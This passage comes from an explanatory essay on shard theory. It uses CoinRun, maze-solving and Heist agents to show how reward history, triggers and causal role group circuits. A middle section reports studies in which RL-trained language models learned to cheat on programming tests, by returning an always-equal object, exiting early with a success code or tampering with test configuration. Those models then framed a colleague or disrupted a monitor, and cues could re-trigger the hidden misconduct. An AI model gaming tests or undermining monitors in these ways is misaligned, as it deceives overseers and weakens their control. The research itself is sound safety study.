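| $u_4$ | $-1$ | 0 |

Multiplying across each row and adding up the products gives $K(\text{light}, \text{tone}) = -2$. This quantity is an entry of the empirical neural tangent kernel, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as measuring how similarly two examples respond to a tiny change in the parameters. For the punished turn,

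$$\Delta d(\text{tone}) = 0.1 \times 0.731 \times K(\text{light}, \text{tone}) = -0.146$$

In the original policy no parameter affected both contexts, so $K$ was zero and the tone was unaffected.

This calculation doesn't depend on food, so a gain could also link $u_1$ to a component with a different history. The table below gives the result of the same step for each possible partner. In each case the gain starts at 1 and counts double for $u_1$.

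| Components sharing a gain | $K(\text{light}, \text{tone})$ | P(left) in light | P(left) in tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.759 | 0.500 |
| $u_1, u_2$ (same history) | $-2$ | 0.797 | 0.464 |
| $u_1, u_3$ (same causal role) | $+2$ | 0.797 | 0.536 |
| $u_1, u_4$ (same trigger) | 0 | 0.745 | 0.500 |

When $u_1$ shares a gain with $u_3$, the agent also becomes more likely to go left in the tone, though one component came from food and the other from the exit. When $u_1$ shares a gain with $u_4$, the punishment still has no effect in the tone, and it has less effect in the light because raising the gain also strengthens the push to the right.

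So reward history matters here only through which parameters the components ended up sharing. Anyone who can inspect the gain can calculate the step without knowing which rewards trained it, which bears on whether history should count once the weights are known. Someone who can't inspect the gain might still use history as a clue. If training on one kind of reward tends to produce components that share parameters, then knowing that food reward produced both $u_1$ and $u_2$ is a reason to expect that changing one will change the other.

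The closest published example to this one is in *Ray Interference* (2019), which studies a softmax policy that sees a context, takes one action and receives a reward of 1 if the action matches the context. Each context has its own row of weights, but all contexts share a single set of biases, so learning in one context can affect another. Real networks share far more than this, and they need to, because an agent can generalise to new observations only if an update made on a training state also changes its policy on states it hasn't seen (*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The version of the policy with four separate strengths can't generalise in this way.

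### What the example leaves out

The example works only because the trainer froze half of the policy. If all four strengths had started at zero and been free to change throughout, every reward in the light would have moved $u_1$ and $u_4$ by equal and opposite amounts, so they could not have ended up at 2 and 1. Food and the exit would each have shaped both strengths. A method that clusters weight updates, like Drori's, would have grouped $u_1$ with $u_4$, as the trigger criterion does. This supports Pope and Turner's conjecture that a shard fires most strongly in the situations where reward built it, at least for a policy this simple under ordinary training.

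The optimiser is also simpler than most. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that an update may depend on the optimiser's state as well as the current gradient. With Adam, a running average left over from an earlier reward in the tone could move $u_2$ during a step taken in the light, even with no shared gain. History would then affect the next step through the optimiser's state, which someone with only the finished weights could not see.

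In the example, each score is a plain sum, so the kernel gives the exact change in $d$. In a network with several layers, it gives only an approximation, and the kernel changes as the weights do. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on language models that refuse too much, uses an approximation of this kind from Ren and Sutherland, with an error term that grows with the square of the learning rate. Ablation is also more complicated in a network with layers, because removing an early component can change whether later ones become active, whereas the four components in the example never affect one another.

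Each trial also ends after one choice. No component can steer towards a goal the way a cheese circuit would in a maze, because each component pushes in one fixed direction and receives no information about where the food is.

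## What if a circuit built by one kind of reward fires in new contexts?

The invented policy encounters only a light or a tone. An agent in use will eventually encounter something that was not in its training, and a circuit built by one kind of reward may be active there too. This does not affect how the history criterion groups circuits, because a circuit's history is the same wherever it fires, but it can change how the trigger and causal role criteria group them.

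### A coin in the wrong place

The standard case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play it from the pixels on the screen. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin, which also ended the episode. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. But during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

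The team then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward.

The failure is hard to see in the agent's score because a randomly placed coin often lies on the way to the right-hand end. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

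Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in varying shares of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents far less likely to run past a moved coin, and larger shares helped more. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over only the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agent still learned to go for coins anywhere. All these versions gave the same reward for touching the coin, but they differed in whether running to the end of the level always earned that reward.

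Langosco and colleagues let the original agent pass through the wall at the end to find out what it was heading for. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, so the wall wasn't its goal. The training method also produces a critic, which predicts future reward and helps the algorithm evaluate the policy's actions. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall, and a coin in view made no clear difference to them. The same coin rewards had therefore produced a policy that went right and a critic that predicted the most reward near the wall.

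Any shard count here is an inference from Langosco and colleagues' results, since they weren't counting shards. By reward history there is one shard, which fires widely, because everything the agent learned came from a single reward, the coin. By trigger, the count depends on which levels are sampled. In the training levels the coin and the end wall come into view together, so components that respond to either one have much the same trigger sets and count as one shard. Adding levels where the coin has been moved separates these components and enlarges the trigger set of whatever makes the agent run right. By causal role, the running circuit is one shard in both kinds of level if its role is to move the agent right. If its role is to bring the agent to the coin, it reliably does so only in the training levels.

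In another of the team's games, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When the team reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it had no use for half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying. A circuit that responds to the look of a key, and fires even when the key is useless, would explain this.

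Both games are consistent with Pope and Turner's conjecture that shards fire most strongly in situations like those in which they formed. Moving the coin or adding surplus keys changes little for a circuit that responds to platforms or to the shape of a key, and only an observer who knows what the reward was for would see the situation as new.

### From cheating on tests to framing a colleague

A language model can face new contexts that are much further from its training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks from the company's own training. A model earned reward when its code passed tests, and it could pass some of them by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Models that learned to cheat also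 behaved badly in evaluations unrelated to the programming tasks. This is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of misconduct leads to many others. Betley and colleagues first found it in models trained to write insecure code.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with openly available models. The tasks allowed three cheats modelled on Anthropic's. A program could return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test expects, stop early with the code that signals success, or tamper with a file that controls how the tests run. The models learned about these cheats either from the prompt or from made-up articles given to them before reinforcement learning. The evaluations, adapted from Anthropic's, included one about framing a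 colleague and one about disrupting a monitoring system.

Of the models that had learned from articles, the most affected had 7 billion parameters. It framed the colleague in 65% of trials and disrupted the monitor in 4%. A second run with a different random seed gave 39% and 10%. A larger model from the same family framed the colleague in 25% of trials in one run and 15% in the other. These are the institute's figures for its own models, not Anthropic's for Claude.

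The cheating was much more consistent than the misconduct that followed. Golechha and colleagues also trained models on the same tasks with the cheats disabled, and the 7-billion-parameter model still drifted towards misconduct, so it is unclear how much of its misconduct score came from cheating. In two of the four models, reading the articles raised the score before any reward, which Anthropic had not found with its own model. So at least some of the spread didn't come from reward.

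MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave their models safety training, with rewards based on human preferences and prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that misconduct disappeared from chat-like evaluations but persisted on agentic tasks, in which a model carries out work instead of just answering questions. On some of these tasks, up to 70% of the original effect remained.

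Applying the shard criteria to this case takes more guesswork than it did for CoinRun, because nobody has identified the circuits involved. If the rewards for passing tests built whatever produced both the cheating and the framing, it is one shard by the reward-history criterion. But a language model learns a great deal from predicting text before it receives any reward, so the test rewards may only have strengthened a circuit that already existed. Pope and Turner's definition doesn't settle whether that is enough for the circuit to count as downstream of those rewards.

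Under the trigger criterion, there is one enlarged shard if the same components are active in the programming tasks and the office scenario, and a new shard if different components are active in the office. If safety training stopped the original components from becoming active in chats, it shrank the shard without undoing any of the earlier rewards. If it left them active and added others that override them, the old shard did not shrink. Either change could lower the rate of misconduct in chats, so a lower rate would not show which one happened.

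Stopping a program early and blaming a colleague have no action in common. By causal role, they belong to one shard only if it is described more broadly, such as "do what a dishonest assistant would do". Some evidence supports this kind of description. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues eliminated the spread from reward hacking to other bad behaviour by training the model on documents that broke the link between them. Apparently a reward for cheating promotes other misconduct only if the model has learned to associate the two.

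### The same answers under a different prompt

Researchers can test how much the rewarded behaviour determines the trigger by keeping the behaviour fixed and changing the prompt. Two teams did something close to this in October 2025, and both called the technique inoculation prompting. They added an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour during training and left it out when using the model afterwards.

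Both teams used supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward. Their results are still relevant to reward events, because a fine-tuning step on an answer moves the weights in the same direction as a simple policy-gradient step that rewards it. The main difference is that in reinforcement learning the model has to generate the answer itself.

In the simplest experiment in *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on correct answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model would pick up both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals. They also trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You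 are a malicious, evil assistant". When the instruction was removed, these models still wrote insecure code, but they misbehaved much less in other contexts than models trained without it.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to cheating. They trained models on solutions to programming problems that hard-coded the answer to the one visible test. Models cheated less afterwards when the training prompts asked for code that passes only that test than when the prompts left out this request. With two of the four versions of the request, the model also solved more problems correctly than it had before training.

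Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. We can illustrate this with the softmax rule from the fork example by treating a whole answer as one action. The intended change in an answer's score is proportional to $1 - P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gives it. Suppose the model gives a cheating answer a probability of 0.05 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. Then the instruction lowers $1 - P$ from 0.95 to 0.1, which makes the push towards cheating about a tenth as strong.

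If that is right, instructions that bring out the behaviour more strongly should protect better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly an instruction brought out the behaviour and how well it protected, in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, none of their instructions got the untrained model to cheat, yet training with them still reduced cheating, so a weaker push can't be the whole explanation. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that inoculation prompts often fail to bring out misconduct in models that refuse harmful requests.

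Another part of the explanation may be that the model ties the behaviour to the prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that a fixed training prompt with arbitrary content can keep a learned habit from appearing when the prompt is absent, which they call conditionalisation. This effect can also suppress habits the trainer wanted to keep, and rephrasing the prompt from one example to the next reduces it.

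Recontextualisation, a method from a team that includes Turner and Drori, changes the prompt between producing an answer and learning from it. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, a model first answers under prompts that discourage misconduct, then trains on those answers as though they had come from prompts that permit it. This teaches the model to behave well even when its instructions would let it misbehave.

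If the prompt during training helps to set the trigger, then behaviour that seems to have gone should return when something resembling that prompt appears. Dubiński and colleagues tested this for several kinds of training that seem to remove emergent misalignment. They asked the same sort of open-ended questions with and without a cue from the training data:

| Training | Misconduct without a cue | Misconduct with a cue |
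|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 8.7% when the question mentions a fishing trip |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% when the answer must be a Python string |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.41% when the answer must be a Python string |
| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% when the prompt mentions a class |

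The first three rows are for GPT-4o and the last is for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect from the teaching data.

The inoculation instruction can itself become a trigger. The team trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, models trained on this data gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when given a certain formatting request. Most of the inoculated models almost never did so without the instruction, but nearly always did with it. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also elicited the name in a substantial share of answers. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the models never gave the name and others gave it up to 90% of the time.

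Those models were trained on the same examples with the same instruction and differed only in their random seeds. So even a full record of what a model learned from, including the prompts, may not be enough to predict what will trigger the result of that training. The record would also have to include the weight changes.

What triggers a behaviour also depends partly on training examples that don't show it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) kept the instruction on examples that showed the unwanted trait and gave the clean examples a variety of neutral prompts. On average across six set-ups, the trait then appeared less in other contexts than when every example carried the instruction. Similarly, the 2% of CoinRun levels with moved coins showed the network a difference it couldn't see in the other levels.

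It is less certain whether inoculation works as well under real reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues found it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Golechha and colleagues got no such clear result, and some of their highest rates of misconduct came from inoculated models. One difference may be whether a model learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions while instructing it to do so. Repeating the instruction later produced misconduct 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them.

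The history criterion's verdict therefore depends on what a reward event includes. If two events are similar when they reward the same answer, an inoculated model and an ordinary one have matching histories, and their habits count as the same shard despite the different triggers. If the prompt is part of the event, the histories differ, but then history and trigger are no longer independent ways of sorting components. Under the trigger criterion, the inoculated model has a narrower shard. The shards may well match in causal role, since Dubiński and colleagues found that a cue brings back the same broad mixture of harmful advice, extreme views and deception, not just the conduct in the training examples.

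### A new circuit or a stronger old one?

There are two ways a reward for cheating could lead a model to frame a colleague. The reward might build a new circuit whose trigger is broad from the start, covering the office as well as the programming task. Or it might strengthen a broad mechanism the model already has, such as one that helps it write dishonest characters.

We can't tell from behaviour alone whether training strengthened an old mechanism or built a new circuit. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is $-5$ plus the contributions of its active components. Before training, an old mechanism contributes 1 in both contexts, so the probability of misconduct is 0.018 in each. After training, it is 0.5 in each. Training could have raised the old mechanism's contribution from 1 to 5, or left it at 1 and added a new circuit that contributes 4. If we ablated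 the old mechanism, the probability would fall to 0.007 in the first case and 0.269 in the second.

Strengthening a mechanism does not change what first built it or what it responds to, but it can make its trigger set appear to grow. If its activity was 0.8 in programming tasks and 0.4 in the office, a threshold of 0.5 would put only the programming tasks in its trigger set. Doubling its activity everywhere would bring the office in as well, and someone applying the trigger criterion would report a larger shard even though the mechanism was only responding more strongly to the same things.

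To decide between the explanations, a researcher would need to look inside the model before and after training. They would first find the components that drive the misconduct after training, then check whether the earlier model had them, whether they were active in the same contexts, and whether amplifying them in that model produced the same conduct. Ablating them in the trained model would then show how much of the spread depends on them. The researcher could also hold them fixed during training and see whether the misconduct still spreads, although training might then produce a substitute that would not otherwise have formed.

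In CoinRun, an old mechanism is less likely to be involved, since game-playing agents of this kind start from random weights. At most, early rewards could have built a habit of going right that later rewards strengthened. Langosco and colleagues examined what the critic responded to in the image and found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, but their evidence about the policy itself comes from its behaviour.

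Several findings suggest that older structure plays a part in language models. Tan and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training on unpopular tastes in art and music, so the link to misconduct can hardly have come from the examples alone. They also taught a model made-up associations, such as that a character called Alice writes in capitals, and found that an inoculation prompt relying on such an association worked only after the model had learned it. Like the documents that broke the link between cheating and bad behaviour, these results show that what a model learned earlier affects how far a habit spreads. Training may therefore be strengthening an existing mechanism, but earlier learning might instead determine how broad a trigger a new circuit gets.

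Inoculation adapters test the idea more directly. In *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train a small set of weights to produce the unwanted trait. They freeze this set and keep it attached while they train a second set on examples that show both wanted and unwanted traits, then remove the first set. Because the first set already supplies the unwanted trait, there is less pressure on the second to learn it. The method shows that strengthening a trait in one place can keep the rest of the model from learning it, but it doesn't show which components ordinary training would have changed.

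Some studies have examined the models' internals. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues, who found features of a "misaligned persona" that control emergent misalignment. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) takes such evidence to mean that the misconduct comes from general features, not isolated local policies. Dubiński and colleagues also cite Lasnier and colleagues, who studied models that switch language when a planted trigger appears. The attention heads that the trigger activated overlapped substantially with those that normally encode the output language, so the trigger had largely taken over an existing circuit. This is probably the best evidence for a strengthened mechanism, but switching languages is much simpler than framing a colleague. For reward hacking in open models, Golechha and colleagues leave the causal path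 to misalignment to future work.

There is also internal evidence about what counts as a new context. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained two sizes of the Qwen model on bad advice, inoculated with the instruction about a malicious, evil assistant. The smaller model misbehaved in 1.2% of answers without an instruction and in 48.1% with the original one. The team then tried many other instructions and recorded the model's internal state just before it began each answer. They compared this state with its average during training, and separately measured how similar each instruction's text was to the original. They did the same for models inoculated against capital letters. The table shows how well each kind of similarity predicted the order in which instructions brought the behaviour back, where 1 is a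 perfect match and 0 is no relation:

| Behaviour | Model size | Internal similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misconduct | 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

An instruction that looks new to a reader can therefore put the model in much the same state as an instruction from its training. This supports Pope and Turner's decision to define context by the inputs that reach a circuit, and it weakens some apparent exceptions to their conjecture. It also suggests that a trigger set should group observations by the network state they produce, not by their wording.

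Conversely, a trait should be hard to trigger if it was learned in a context whose internal state nobody can reproduce by typing. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the instruction with a specially trained label. None of 1,040 typed prompts reproduced the internal state that the label produces in Qwen, and on the reward-hacking task no typed prompt brought back much of the trait. However, the method failed on two other tasks, including one where the label itself worked as an instruction to be mean.

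A cue's effect can also depend on training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), telling a model that it was in quarantine raised its misconduct on unfamiliar questions from 17% to 37% after fine-tuning on risky advice. Before that fine-tuning, the rate was 2% with or without the cue. Both explanations predict this, since training could have connected the cue to a new circuit or made an old one strong enough to affect the model's answers.

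Kwon and colleagues describe their results as correlational. A causal test would change the internal state directly, keep the prompt the same, and check whether the misconduct appeared. Even a positive result would identify only what activates the mechanism now. To learn whether the mechanism existed before the training that made it visible, someone would have to run the same test on the model from before that training.

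## What if one context triggers several circuits?

In CoinRun, a habit built by one reward carried over to new scenes. The reverse problem arises when one scene activates several circuits at once. The trigger criterion then tends to put them in one shard, regardless of what built them or what they do.

In Pope and Turner's example, a donut shard, a hedonic shard (concerned with pleasure in general) and a social shard all push someone towards the same donut. Suppose that eating donuts built the donut shard, pleasures of all kinds built the hedonic shard, and good company built the social shard. The history criterion then gives three shards. But an observer who had watched only this scene would count one shard by trigger, since the same donut among the same friends activates all three, and one by causal role, since all three move the hand towards the donut. To separate them by either criterion,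 the observer would have to change the scene. Removing the friends should deactivate the social shard, and replacing the donut with ice cream should deactivate the donut shard.

The best-studied real case is the opposite. The agent received only one kind of reward in training, but it seems to have circuits that pull it toward different places.

### A mouse with two destinations

The invented team that removed "the cheese shard" from a maze agent has a real counterpart. Langosco and colleagues, who ran the CoinRun experiments, also trained 15 networks to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The networks differed in how close to the top-right corner the cheese had to be during training.

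In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained to move a mouse through mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. The network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, and it receives an image of the whole maze at every step. When the cheese is outside those squares, the mouse reaches it in some mazes, goes to the top-right corner in others, and occasionally reaches neither.

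To see whether the choice was predictable, the team collected 5,239 runs in mazes with a "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner, many steps from the decision square, or far from the decision square in a straight line.

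The effect of straight-line distance is surprising, because only the number of steps affects how soon the mouse can get its reward. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it, and that the network has several context-dependent goals. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the post that first described the project, reports that the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner in one maze, but won't make a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner in another. This fits Pope and Turner's conjecture about where shards fire most strongly.

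The number of destinations also depended on where the cheese had been in training. According to a follow-up post by Turner, the network trained with cheese always in the exact corner square never detoured toward cheese placed elsewhere. The reward was the same, but that network did not need a circuit that located the cheese.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 channels. Each is a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. When Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around, the high values in 11 of these channels moved with it. Channel 55, for example, has positive values where the cheese is and negative values elsewhere.

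If these channels carry only the position of the cheese, replacing their values with those from a different maze should make no difference as long as the cheese is in the same place. The team tried this in 200 mazes. The most probable action at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in the same place, and in 40% when the cheese was elsewhere. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position, but apparently carry something else too.

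The contrast was weaker when the team averaged the change in action probabilities over every square of a maze. The average change was 0.88% with the cheese in the same place and 1.26% with it in a random place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. Averaging can hide large changes at a few important squares, but Turner, Mini and colleagues report that Turner had expected a clearer result.

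Mini and colleagues also tried to send the mouse to places without cheese. Raising one number in channel 55, out of 32,768 at that layer, often drew the mouse to the matching part of the maze. This worked best for targets near the route to the top-right corner. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the shortest path to the target. A two-step path with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 would score 0.6, though the mouse would follow it only 36% of the time, so the score is not a success rate.

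On 13-by-13 mazes, the average score over all target squares was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they made a smaller edit to all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese circuits that they didn't find. Some of the gap may instead come from the edits, since raising one number per channel only roughly reproduces what real cheese produces. Either way, there is no reason to treat the 11 channels as a complete list.

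The 11 channels also don't all do the same thing. Turner, Mini and colleagues found that raising a number in channel 88 had much the same effect as raising one in channel 55, but channel 42 behaved very differently and seemed to matter only in certain parts of the maze. Setting channel 55 to zero weakened cheese-seeking reliably but only slightly. A reply in the comments on their post suggests thinking of the channels as gates to slightly different computations, each producing cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions.

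### Subtracting the cheese and adding the corner

The team also found ways to adjust the pull of the cheese and the pull of the corner without identifying every component involved. For the cheese, they ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, both times with the mouse at the start. The difference in activity at the middle layer is the "cheese vector", which they then subtracted from the network's activity at every step of a run.

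Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding it made no difference. Mini and colleagues think that subtracting the vector mostly stops the network from detecting cheese at a particular location. Subtracting it usually looks the same as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of where it was in the first. This would also explain why adding the vector does nothing, since the network already detects the cheese.

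Turner compared a maze with a copy in which the mouse could get further up into the top-right corner. Adding the difference in activity between the two mazes, the "top-right vector", often drew the mouse all the way into the corner. Subtracting it had almost no effect, and Turner says he doesn't know why.

When he subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, he got both effects, which he describes as roughly additive. If a single mechanism controlled both pulls, the two changes would probably interfere with each other, so this is some evidence for separate mechanisms. But each vector can change activity anywhere in the layer, so we can't tell from the experiment which components belong to which mechanism.

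### One shard, two or eleven?

In the comments on the first post, Turner wrote that "we looked for 'shards', and (I think) found them." He cited channels 55 and 42 as evidence that goals consist of subshards, which researchers can manipulate separately. The team did not count shards by history, trigger and causal role, so the counts below are inferences from its results.

All the rewards in this network's training came from reaching cheese near the top-right corner. If that makes the reward events similar, the history criterion puts the cheese-tracking channels, the tendency to go to the corner and the ability to get round walls in a single shard. A finer comparison of reward events might give more than one shard. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), a study of the same network, offers a "wild guess" that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and only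 later to go to the cheese. If so, early and late rewards may have changed the weights in different ways, and a method like Drori's could perhaps separate their effects, given the weight updates from the training run.

The trigger criterion could also give one shard. Each observation shows the whole maze, so in an ordinary sample the cheese and the top-right corner are always both visible. The cheese circuits and whatever pulls the mouse to the corner would then have almost the same trigger sets. Adding mazes without cheese to the sample would separate the trigger sets and give two shards.

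The count could rise much further if the components were single numbers in the grids instead of whole channels. A number in the upper left of channel 55 is positive only when the cheese is in the upper left of the maze, and the matching numbers in the other ten channels should behave similarly. The trigger criterion would group those 11 numbers into one shard. That could give as many as 256 cheese shards, one for each position in the grid.

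The causal-role criterion comes closest to Turner's description. If roles are immediate actions, channel 55 has no fixed role, because the cheese can be in any direction. If roles are destinations, the 11 cheese-tracking channels push towards the cheese and something else pushes towards the corner. That makes two shards, with the 11 channels as subshards of the cheese shard. Two may be too few, because Turner, Mini and colleagues stress that the agent's goals are not just some combination of getting the cheese and going to the top right. Since a subshard can also count as a small shard, there could be 11 cheese shards at this layer, plus any that the team missed.

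Turner's claim to have found several shards is reasonable if different destinations mean different shards. But on a strict reading of the definition he wrote with Pope, which relies on similar reward events, the same evidence may show only one shard.

A different objection, from one commenter, was that channel 55 might simply encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is, not a desire for it. A reply argued that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a target that tracks the cheese, so changing the apparent position of the cheese changes part of the motivation. Ablating the channel can't settle this, because the mouse should become less likely to turn towards the cheese in either case. But the answer affects how we count shards. If an agent sought cheese in some situations and avoided it in others, the circuits for seeking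 and avoiding could both take the cheese's position from the same channels, which would then belong to both shards or to neither.

### Closer to the choice of action

The count also depends on the layer. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the network's last convolutional layer, which is much closer to the choice of action, and finds channels that correspond to directions. Channel 121 pushes the mouse up, channel 73 pushes it right, and channel 21 seems to push it down or left.

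During training, following these directions led to the cheese. With the cheese elsewhere, they often lead to the corner. The author tested channel 73 with the mouse at the decision square, using only mazes where the channel was highly active. The mouse nearly always went right, but where this led depended on where the cheese was:

| Position of the cheese | Mouse goes right, towards the cheese | Mouse goes right, towards the corner | Mouse doesn't go right |
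|---|---|---|---|
| In its training area | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Elsewhere | 33% | 65% | 2% |

The author then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is usually a mistake. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% before, even though the channel had helped it reach the cheese in training.

Someone who studied only this layer would naturally sort its channels by direction and might never find a cheese shard or a corner shard. Channel 121 helps the mouse reach the cheese in one maze and the corner in another, so it wouldn't fit into just one group if channels were sorted by destination. One could let shards overlap, as Drori does, or look for them only in the middle of the network, but the definition of a shard doesn't require either.

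Direction channels also appear in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto goal squares. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a high value at a location in one of these channels means the network will push a box there in the channel's direction. The network uses the channels to build a plan, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. Parts of different plans can therefore share a channel if they involve pushes in the same direction.

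### Several targets in the same channels

The maze has only one kind of target. In Heist, a related game, the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key to open three locks, and then reach a gem. In a later experiment on a smaller network that had learned to play Heist, largely the same channels were active for all of these targets, at different levels, rather than a separate set for each.

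In a test maze without locks, the agent could go straight to any target, but it still took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every number in one layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time.

The explanation seems to be what the experimenter calls spatial gating. Values are strongly negative in the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and rise towards zero as it collects the objects there. When the experimenter set the values to zero in three arms of a four-armed maze, the agent went to the remaining arm every time. It avoided the zeroed arms even after the experimenter shuffled the objects among them, so the gate seems to mark places rather than keys.

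With channels as the components, it is hard to find separate blue-key and green-key shards in this network. The two keys activate the same channels, and a channel's effect on the agent's choice depends on how active it is. It seems more natural to describe one mechanism with several settings. The history criterion doesn't separate the keys either, because the agent needed all three to finish a level that had all three locks. However, most of these results come from a single checkpoint of one small network, and large shifts in activity can put a network in states it would never reach in normal play.

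### Testing whether two circuits are separate

When two circuits are active at the same time, an experimenter can ablate each one alone and then both together. Let $d$ be the score for the action of interest minus the score for the alternative. If $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the drops in $d$ from ablating circuits A and B separately, and $E_{AB}$ is the drop from ablating both, the interaction is

$$I = E_{AB} - (E_A + E_B)$$

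If the interaction is zero, the two effects add up, which suggests that the circuits work separately on that observation. The table gives some invented examples:

| Arrangement | $E_A$ | $E_B$ | $E_{AB}$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B push separately | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| A detects the cheese and B passes the signal on | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Either A or B is enough | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| B starts only when A stops | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | +1.5 |
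| A and B push separately, and C starts when both stop | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

If circuit B only passes on circuit A's signal, ablating either one removes their whole influence on behavior, so adding the two effects counts that influence twice. A positive interaction, where ablating both has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, suggests that each circuit can compensate for the loss of the other.

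The last two rows show how backup circuits can mislead the test. In the fourth row, A normally supplies a push of 2. When A is ablated, B starts up and supplies 1.5, so the total push falls by only 0.5. B does nothing in the intact network, but the interaction suggests that A and B were both contributing. In the last row, A and B are separate, but a third circuit, C, supplies a push of 1 when both are ablated. The resulting negative interaction makes it look as if one of them was passing on the other's signal.

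To detect a backup, the experimenter can record what the other circuits do during each ablation, then repeat the ablation while holding a suspected backup at its normal level. In the fourth row, holding B at its usual zero reveals A's full effect and removes the interaction. But the experimenter has to choose carefully what to hold fixed, because if B were passing on A's signal, holding it at its normal level would hide A's effect completely.

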